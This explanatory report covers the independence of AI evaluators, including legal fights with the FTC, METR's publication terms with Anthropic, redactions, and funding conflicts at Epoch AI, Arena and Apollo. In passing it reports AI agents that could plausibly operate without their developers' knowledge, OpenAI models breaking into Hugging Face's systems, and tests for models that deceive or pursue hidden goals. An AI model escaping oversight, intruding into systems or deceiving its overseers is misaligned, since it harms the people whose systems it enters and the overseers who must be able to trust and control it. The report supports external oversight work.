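
### NewsGuard's lawsuit

NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, asking a court to block the demand for documents and the Omnicom condition, which it called a "blacklist". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the FTC called NewsGuard's accusations "untethered from both law and fact".

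On 16 April the FTC withdrew the demand, saying that the settlement with the three agencies had resolved the matter, which made NewsGuard's case harder. NewsGuard argued that the settlement had spread the damage to more agencies. But Judge Dabney Friedrich refused a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm before the case ended. Courts usually don't treat lost sales as irreparable, since the losing party can pay for them later. But the federal government is generally immune from such damages claims, so that reasoning doesn't fit this case well.

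NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden (MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). The appeals court in Washington heard the case in October, and the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what kind of harm the FTC had caused (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). They had not announced a decision by early December.

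Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the media, had more success against the FTC. In 2023 it reported that X was showing major brands' ads next to antisemitic posts. The FTC later demanded its records, including documents about both NewsGuard and the Center. Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 a judge blocked the demand because it was probably retaliation. The D.C. Circuit (2025) refused to suspend that order, with one judge dissenting. The two sides settled in May 2026. The FTC withdrew its demand and promised not to issue a comparable one, and each side paid its own costs, according to Mondaq.

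NewsGuard and Media Matters raised similar complaints about an FTC investigation, but they went to court at different stages. Media Matters sued within weeks and asked a judge to stop a demand that was still in force. NewsGuard cooperated for about eight months before it sued. Cooperating may have seemed easier at first, but NewsGuard handed over 41,000 pages of records that it could not take back. By the time Friedrich ruled, the FTC had dropped its demand to NewsGuard.

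### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so it does not stop OpenAI from closing a critic's account. But it can limit what a company wins in court, as it does in defamation cases, because a court that awards damages is using state power.

When an agency punishes a critic, the critic can sue for retaliation. In its reply to NewsGuard's petition, the FTC set out the first two parts of the legal test: the target must have engaged in protected speech, and the agency's action must be serious enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking. The target must also show that the speech caused the action. This is usually the hardest part, because agencies have lawful reasons for most investigations and rarely admit to unlawful ones. NewsGuard could quote Ferguson's public attacks on it as evidence, but an AI evaluator that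 received a politely worded request for documents might have nothing similar to quote.

A group targeted by the government does not have to show that its work was unbiased. NewsGuard argued that the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if NewsGuard's ratings favoured one side, and the law supports this argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government may not interfere with private speech merely to correct what it sees as an ideological imbalance. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials may not coerce other companies into punishing a speaker on the government's behalf.

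NewsGuard's situation shows why that second rule can be hard to use. The restrictions bind the agencies, which agreed to them. Omnicom had a $13.5 billion deal to complete and little reason to risk it for one supplier. The settlements did not require anyone to show that a NewsGuard rating was wrong, just as the congressional committee that listed Consumers Union as subversive did not have to find fault with its tests. A government that disliked an AI evaluator could similarly use a merger approval or a contract to bar a company from relying on the evaluator's scores.

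Immigration law leaves staff even more exposed. Courts have generally held that the First Amendment protects foreigners living in the United States, but Preska's ruling concerned where Ahmed could raise that protection. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and a person may have to go through immigration proceedings, possibly in detention, before an independent court considers a constitutional claim. The July injunction helps only while it remains in force. Many AI researchers are not citizens, and testing whether chatbots repeat disinformation is close to the work that the State Department's policy targeted. An evaluator can reduce the risk to a project by not making it depend on one person who could be detained, but this does little for that person.

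Legal costs are a problem even for groups that win. Anti-SLAPP laws can make a company pay for a failed lawsuit, but they do not reimburse a group for answering an agency's demand for records. A federal law lets some small organisations recover legal fees after beating the government in court, if the government's position was not substantially justified. A settlement like the one Media Matters accepted pays nothing. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, filed NewsGuard's suit, but NewsGuard had already spent months collecting documents and meeting FTC staff.

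## METR and the right to publish after privileged access

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and NewsGuard test chatbots that anyone can use. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, often studies unreleased models and internal company practices, so it has to agree with each company on what it may publish. In 2026, AI companies gave up the right to block some of METR's reports. They kept the right to remove confidential facts, and in November Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence behind one important finding.

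METR tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks by themselves and whether they could escape human control. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. METR produced the other three, all from 2025, without any company's involvement. They covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it free use of their models.

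### Reports that companies could approve

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. A company with that right can block a report without disputing any of its findings. If METR published anyway, the company could sue for breach of contract, even if the report was true.

METR also reviews companies' assessments of their own risks. In 2025, Anthropic let it review a pilot report on sabotage by AI models, and much of the evidence that METR (2025) considered was already in the public version. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy with five passages that it had cut from the public version. A reviewer who sees the redacted passages can at least tell whether a company has hidden something important.

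METR's own rules also limit what its staff can say. METR says that only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it, and that they refer to it by an animal code name even among themselves. Staff who comment on a company must rely only on public information. They may say that one company's model did better than another's in METR's tests, but METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements outside official communications, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. These rules make companies more willing to share secrets, but they also mean that the public learns what METR has seen almost entirely through its official reports, which makes the terms for those reports important.

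### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR negotiated agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint study of the AI agents that the companies used internally. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on the negotiations. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start operating without their developers' knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not yet make such an operation hard to stop. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes how the study worked:

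1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. It could have others removed or made anonymous.
4. Until it had approved any such facts, a company could leave the study without METR announcing it.
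5. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.
6. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

The fifth step helped METR, because a company could no longer block the report just because it disliked the conclusions. The fourth step weakened that protection by letting a company read the private report about itself, decide that the study was going badly and leave. Readers could see that four companies had stayed, but could not tell whether a fifth had dropped out. By contrast, the trade press reported vLex's withdrawal from Vals AI's test of legal research software.

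METR pointed out this weakness, along with several others. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called "a subjective judgment call". Companies had removed other interesting details without notice in the text. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with companies, and that this had affected the study's design and METR's decisions during the study. For example, it objected to relatively few redactions.

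METR had also left out some unflattering claims that it said were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Testers should leave out claims they cannot defend, as Stiftung Warentest learned from the Ritter Sport case. But METR did not say whether it had applied the same standard to flattering claims. If it cut weak criticism and kept weak praise, the report would be biased in the companies' favor even if every sentence in it was true.

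METR also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. This was the study's biggest difference from consumer testing, which mainly helps people choose between named products. The four companies may have supplied different kinds of information, which would have made a ranking unfair. But a finding about the whole industry probably puts less pressure on each company than results that name companies, like those from the audits of face analysis software.

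METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It argued that the study had given it more access to private information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had, and that it had disclosed the redactions that mattered. This defends the main conclusion fairly well, because METR chose the wording and no company could veto it. It is less convincing for the details, since readers have to trust METR's judgement about which omissions were unimportant. One commenter wrote that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation, and thought the admissions might be the most important part of the report.

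### METR's criticism of an Anthropic risk report

METR criticised Anthropic by name in the same month. In February 2026 Anthropic had published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR reviewed the section making this argument and did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the surrounding software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR raised several objections:

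- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1%.
- Five employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which could have pushed the results in one direction. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.
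- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which might have encouraged reassuring answers.
- AI could speed up research dramatically before it replaced researchers entirely, and Anthropic's argument did not deal with that possibility.

METR also found a clear error. One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic followed up, so Anthropic could speak for only 15 of the 16.

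METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

A mutual nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to remove sensitive information from this review or veto it entirely, but it did neither. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished text on 27 April. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. This was a better safeguard than the one in the Frontier Risk Report, where a company could withdraw without the public knowing.

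METR expected Anthropic to respond by clarifying that one employee had never directly answered and by adding the word "modest", which the survey itself used, to its description of the software improvements. METR published both its original review and a second version that took these corrections into account, and recommended the original to readers (METR). The corrections removed one significant objection and one minor one, but they did not give the survey a more precise scale or a larger sample, and METR still judged the evidence inadequate.

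The review shows that an evaluator with privileged access can publish serious criticism even when the company has a veto. But it tested Anthropic's tolerance less than it appears to, because METR agreed that the model was safe and objected only to Anthropic's reasoning. If METR had found the model dangerous, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to use its veto.

### The dispute over publication in autumn 2026

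In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies planned to let evaluators work inside their offices.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the people said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

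According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

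This evidence is not ideal, because it comes from unnamed people describing unfinished negotiations, but the companies' replies confirm part of it. Anthropic acknowledged that it could still block a new evaluator's report. New evaluators do make more mistakes, and Consumers Union's child seat test shows how badly a tester can go wrong with an unfamiliar method. But a company can point out mistakes without a veto. An evaluator that must get through a probation period also has a reason to make its first report gentle.

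A ban on working at two companies at once would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies. METR could get around it by assigning a separate team to each company, though each team would have to describe its findings to the other without revealing the company's secrets. A smaller evaluator might have to choose one company.

### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information defined in advance, but it also decides which facts fall within them.

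Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to examine the private information and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public.

Fixed categories are better than a general veto because Anthropic cannot remove a sentence just for being embarrassing. How much they protect METR depends on how broad they are and who applies them. Anthropic cited information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material, but an evaluator trying to work out how fast a company's AI is improving would want that same information. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Under the October terms,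 Anthropic has the final say in those disputes.

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their publishing, because US bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. The examiners also have a legal right to enter, and they report to a government agency that can order a bank to change. METR cannot order changes, so publication is its main way of holding Anthropic to account.

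### What Anthropic removed in November

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

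Anthropic's right to redact was broader here than in its October announcement, covering any non-public information with no mention of fixed categories. METR had started its autumn work in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied. If so, the assessment shows how much Anthropic wanted to remove, but it is not a clear test of the new terms.

The loss was serious because outsiders benefit most from seeing evidence for themselves when it is hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Redactions can also mislead readers even if the company chooses them honestly. Suppose METR has ten pieces of evidence, six suggesting that research has sped up a lot and four suggesting that it hasn't. If five of the six would reveal training methods and Anthropic removes them,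 readers see one piece for a large speed-up and four against.

METR still published findings that no outsider could have made. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

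Anthropic's public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. An evaluator without access to the private report could not have shown how close the estimate was to two, and an evaluator whose agreement let Anthropic approve the text might not have been able to publish the figure.

METR disagreed with Anthropic on another point that day. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the same broad right to redact this review, and METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

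### Different rights for different reports

Even after the October announcement, Anthropic had more control over some of METR's work than over the rest. METR also writes short summaries for Anthropic's system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a new model. METR (2026) explained in September that it had drafted the summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and that Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR had used the model for ten business days, and Anthropic had provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

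The summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared on 9 November under the same arrangement (METR (2026)). METR had recorded its observations by 23 September, before the new terms. It directed readers to its longer assessment, which drew on much more internal information, for a fuller picture.

| Publication in 2026 | What the company could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Redact sensitive information or veto the review | No redactions or veto |
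| Frontier Risk Report | Withhold or anonymise its non-public facts | Companies removed some details |
| Summaries in Anthropic's system cards | Review and edit | METR signed off on the edited text |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

A company has a fair claim to edit a document it publishes. But a reader who sees METR's name in a system card could reasonably assume that METR alone chose the words. METR's note about the arrangement helps, and METR could make things clearer by publishing its original draft beside the final text, as it did with the two versions of its review of the February report.

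### What an evaluator gives up for access

With privileged access, METR could compare Anthropic's public and private estimates, but it had to let Anthropic decide how much of the evidence readers would see. Artificial Analysis could publish its hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra without asking OpenAI, though it could not have made a comparison like METR's.

Deeper access can also prevent harm before anything is published. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that a single METR employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks at Anthropic. Publishing such findings immediately could help attackers, so some secrecy is justified. Secrecy is less justified when its main purpose is to keep a fact from competitors.

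Working inside a company doesn't guarantee enough access either. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field is too young to rely on private judgements. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider can simply verify. She therefore thinks the public needs the evidence itself. The child seat case supports her, because the government discovered the error in the crash speed only after getting the data. If Anthropic has removed the data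 from a METR report, outside experts have little chance of finding a similar mistake.

Full publication would have drawbacks too. If Anthropic knew that METR could publish anything it saw, it would probably show METR less, and the arrangement doesn't oblige it to show METR everything. METR might then publish complete evidence about only a small part of the problem. Some secrecy is worth accepting if it lets an evaluator investigate something that would otherwise stay entirely private, as long as readers can tell how much is missing.

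### Contract terms that could help

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information while the evaluator keeps editorial control. The evaluator would say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions and would publish a detailed report at least every three months. A fixed schedule would make a missing report obvious, an advantage they could have emphasized more. An evaluator should also announce each participating company at the start of a study and name any that leave, so that none can withdraw unnoticed, though this might make companies less willing to join.

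The company should not make the final decision on what counts as sensitive. An outside expert bound by the same confidentiality agreement could settle disputes within a few days. The contract could require the company to give a written reason for each redaction, and could let the evaluator state which way the redacted evidence points. METR could then write, for example, that the redacted material made a large speed-up more likely, without revealing a training method. Commercial redactions could expire after a year or so, since most of these secrets lose their value quickly. Instructions that would help someone build a weapon should stay secret for longer.

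Contracts should also let evaluators publish anything they could have learned without special access. If METR measured a failure in a public product while holding private information about the same model, a badly written confidentiality clause could stop it from publishing a result that Artificial Analysis would be free to publish. An exception for findings that can be reproduced through the public product would prevent this. Stan mentions a contract seen by Reuters under which companies already let evaluators publish even confidential details without consent. That goes further than the terms METR has described, and companies with valuable secrets will probably resist it.

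Redactions also create a legal danger for the evaluator. An evaluator sued over a harsh opinion can argue in its defence that it disclosed the facts behind the opinion, but this defence is weaker if the company has removed those facts. The company could then sue over a conclusion whose evidence it had suppressed. The evaluator might still win by proving the conclusion true, but only after an expensive case. The contract should bar the company from suing over any conclusion that relies on redacted evidence, at least if the evaluator reached it honestly.

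Evaluators will sometimes find a serious danger that they cannot safely describe in public. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and then, if that fails, to a government agency. The agreement would need to permit this expressly, because a general duty of confidentiality could otherwise stop them from telling regulators. The company should also publish a response stating which recommendations it will follow.

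None of these terms would stop a company from declining to renew an agreement after a bad report. A long minimum term would help, as would a law requiring outside checks. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules. A developer subject to such a law could still drop a critical evaluator but would have to hire another. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators' access and independence.

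## Who pays AI evaluators and who chooses them

Many AI evaluators earn part of their income from the companies whose models they test, and those companies usually also choose which outsiders may examine their private systems. METR takes no money from AI companies, so Anthropic could not cut METR's budget after a harsh report, but it could refuse to renew METR's access.

### METR's donors

According to METR's *Updates*, the nonprofit raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is far more than the roughly $17 million it announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) as its share of a joint project with the research institute RAND. Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so the $71 million is not an annual budget.

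METR's listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little by giving technical advice to the European AI Office. METR lists no AI company as a donor and refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

That last rule is stricter than METR's earlier position. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Employees often own shares in their company, and a critical report could reduce the value of those shares. Even under that limit, METR could have lost almost half its funding if they had all stopped giving.

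METR accepts "significant free tokens", or free use of AI companies' models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A company could withdraw this access immediately after a bad result. METR could then pay the list price for public models, at least for a while, but it couldn't use donations to buy access to unreleased ones.

The ban on gifts from employees does not cover investors. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. A donor with a stake in a company could quietly decline to renew a grant after a damaging report. This is less dangerous for METR because it has a variety of donors and would be unlikely to lose them all at once.

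### Epoch AI's main donor and paying clients

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks, depends much more on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donor that has given $70,000 or more. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has given $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $47.8 million is about 96% of the total for donations listed with an amount. Consumers Union was far safer in 1938, when each reader paid only a tiny part of its income.

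Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes money mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. If Coefficient Giving stopped its grants, Epoch AI would have to shrink drastically, but it could probably survive losing any one AI company as a client.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all hired Epoch AI to evaluate models or develop tests, and investment firms have hired it for advice and research. Epoch AI says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its public research. Before it takes a job, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. The published list of its contracts may omit those worth less than $30,000 and gives no prices for the rest, so readers cannot tell how much income Epoch AI would lose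 if OpenAI stopped hiring it.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that these shares would rise when its work matters most. But the investment gives it a small financial interest in good news about AI, and a broad stock fund would avoid most of that problem.

### OpenAI's secret funding of FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, shows how an evaluator can damage its reputation through a contract even if its scores are honest. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced the benchmark, a set of difficult new problems written by mathematicians, who had to keep them confidential so that AI companies could not train models on them. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved just over 25%.

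Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. A contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He wrote that OpenAI could see much of the benchmark and that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who was paying.

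Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned.
- It could see all the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising as a private test.
- Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results.
- It needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
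- It also needed permission to announce OpenAI's involvement. It had asked before the November launch and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

Epoch AI was partly at fault for the secrecy. It acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but it had told only some of them, without naming OpenAI.

OpenAI had promised not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters on the post pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. It can run many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep the methods that produce the best scores. OpenAI could do this at any time, while Google would have had to wait for Epoch AI to report a score.

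No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the 25% score was genuine, but he could not vouch for it until his team had finished the private set. In April 2025 Epoch AI published its own, much lower score of about 10% for the released version of o3, as its contract with OpenAI allowed. The two scores did not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems.

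Under the contract's other terms, Epoch AI could not show the problems that OpenAI owns to a neutral expert without OpenAI's consent, even if Google disputed its score on them. OpenAI could also check its own wrong answers against the solutions and report any mistakes in them. This would tend to correct errors that hurt OpenAI and leave errors that hurt its competitors. Such errors were common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12. OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark, though Epoch AI now discloses this.

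### Evaluators that sell to AI companies

Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and sells other services, including market intelligence, advice, data and custom benchmarking. In a podcast summarised in Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*, its founders said that their revenue came from business subscriptions and private benchmarking for AI companies. If OpenAI's models ranked badly, it could therefore cancel any private work it had ordered, but subscribers would have no obvious reason to leave.

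The founders also described a "mystery shopper" policy meant to prevent manipulation. Like Consumers Union's anonymous buying, this makes it harder for a developer to supply a specially prepared product, but it doesn't reduce the developer's power as a client. Artificial Analysis could address that power by publishing what share of its revenue comes from companies it ranks.

Artificial Analysis has another conflict of interest through its investors. AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation* names Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross as seed investors. Both joined Meta's AI division in 2025, and Artificial Analysis ranks Meta's models. Friedman had also paid for the pilot version of FrontierMath. Investors cannot normally take their money back from a start-up, but a start-up that needs more has a reason to keep them happy.

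Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, has grown much faster. Visitors to its website enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to rank the models. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year, rose from $30 million in January 2026 to more than $100 million by the autumn. Its evaluation customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

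The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Arena had raised $250 million. Arena raised another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed led the October round, and both have interests in companies that Arena ranks. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025. These interests partly offset each other, but neither firm would gain from a finding that all the leading models had become less trustworthy.

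The developers could harm Arena more than its investors could. They could cancel their contracts and stop supplying models before release, which would make the ranking less current. Arena could still pay for access to released models and test those, but its valuation depends on revenue growing quickly, and four customers of that size would be hard to replace.

A rating company can also favour its big customers through its rules, without changing any votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Arena replied that this was not unfair because any developer could submit more models. But repeated testing can inflate a score by luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error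 of five points, the highest score will on average be about ten points too high, an advantage that a small developer submitting one version doesn't get.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, openly asks the companies it works for to pay it. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve a fair market price until a better system exists. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also bars employees from taking part in evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

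These rules are sensible, and fees have one advantage over donations because they grow as companies order more tests. But a fixed fee removes only the most obvious incentive to please a client. Apollo still knows that a client who dislikes this year's report may not order another.

| Evaluator | Main income | What a developer could withdraw after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Free model use and private access |
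| Epoch AI | Donations, mostly from Coefficient Giving | Paid evaluations and new benchmark commissions |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private benchmarking | Private benchmarking contracts |
| Arena | Evaluations for developers and other businesses | Contracts and early access to models |
| Apollo Research | Charges the organisations it works for | Future contracts and private access |

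### Rules for auditors whom the companies pay

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider how to manage such conflicts if outside audits become normal in the industry. They agree with Apollo that payment must not depend on the findings. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, keep audits separate from consulting, and wait for a period before moving between an AI company and a firm that audits it. They say the lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited.

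The idea of separating evaluation from consulting comes from financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An auditor in that position could lose more than the audit fee by annoying the client. Selling private advice to a company they rank creates a similar problem for Artificial Analysis and Arena, although they are not auditors in this sense.

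Another common safeguard limits how much an auditor may earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of the auditor's total fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits would work for frontier AI, because so few companies develop it. If five AI developers were an auditor's only clients and each paid the same amount, each would supply 20% of its income. To meet a 10% limit, the auditor would have to earn half of its income elsewhere. It could test chatbots for banks or hospitals, but this might distract it from auditing frontier AI, which only a few organisations can do.

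The paper also recommends standard contracts. Today each developer negotiates terms with each evaluator separately, usually in secret, so a developer can look for an evaluator that accepts less access or a longer delay before publication. Developers would have less reason to do this if every evaluator insisted on the same minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and seven other organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard of this kind. The standard depends on evaluators being willing to turn down work, and a developer could still hire an evaluator outside the forum.

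Companies would still choose their evaluators under all these rules. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 and listed several other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, and a fund financed by an industry levy and run by a regulator or independent body. They did not recommend one, because they found little evidence on how well such systems work.

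### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat required its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

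Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

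Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, tiny particles in the smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so better hiring alone does not explain the improvement.

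Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop coming from the worst polluters. Honest reports had given those factories a reason to fear the regulator. Gujarat later made random assignment part of its audit rules.

Factories got the new system by lottery, so the experiment is strong evidence that the old system caused much of the false reporting. But it tested the four changes together. Checking the auditors' work might have achieved a great deal even without the other changes, and assigning auditors to factories at random might have achieved little without those checks. A government that copied only the central pool could not assume it would get the same 80% improvement.

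### Would it work for AI?

AI evaluators would face much the same incentive. If a developer can choose among five evaluators, the most lenient one has the best chance of being hired, which gives the others a reason to be lenient too. With random assignment, each has a one-in-five chance of being hired, whatever it wrote last time. Paying evaluators from a pool would also stop a developer from paying a lenient evaluator more than a strict one.

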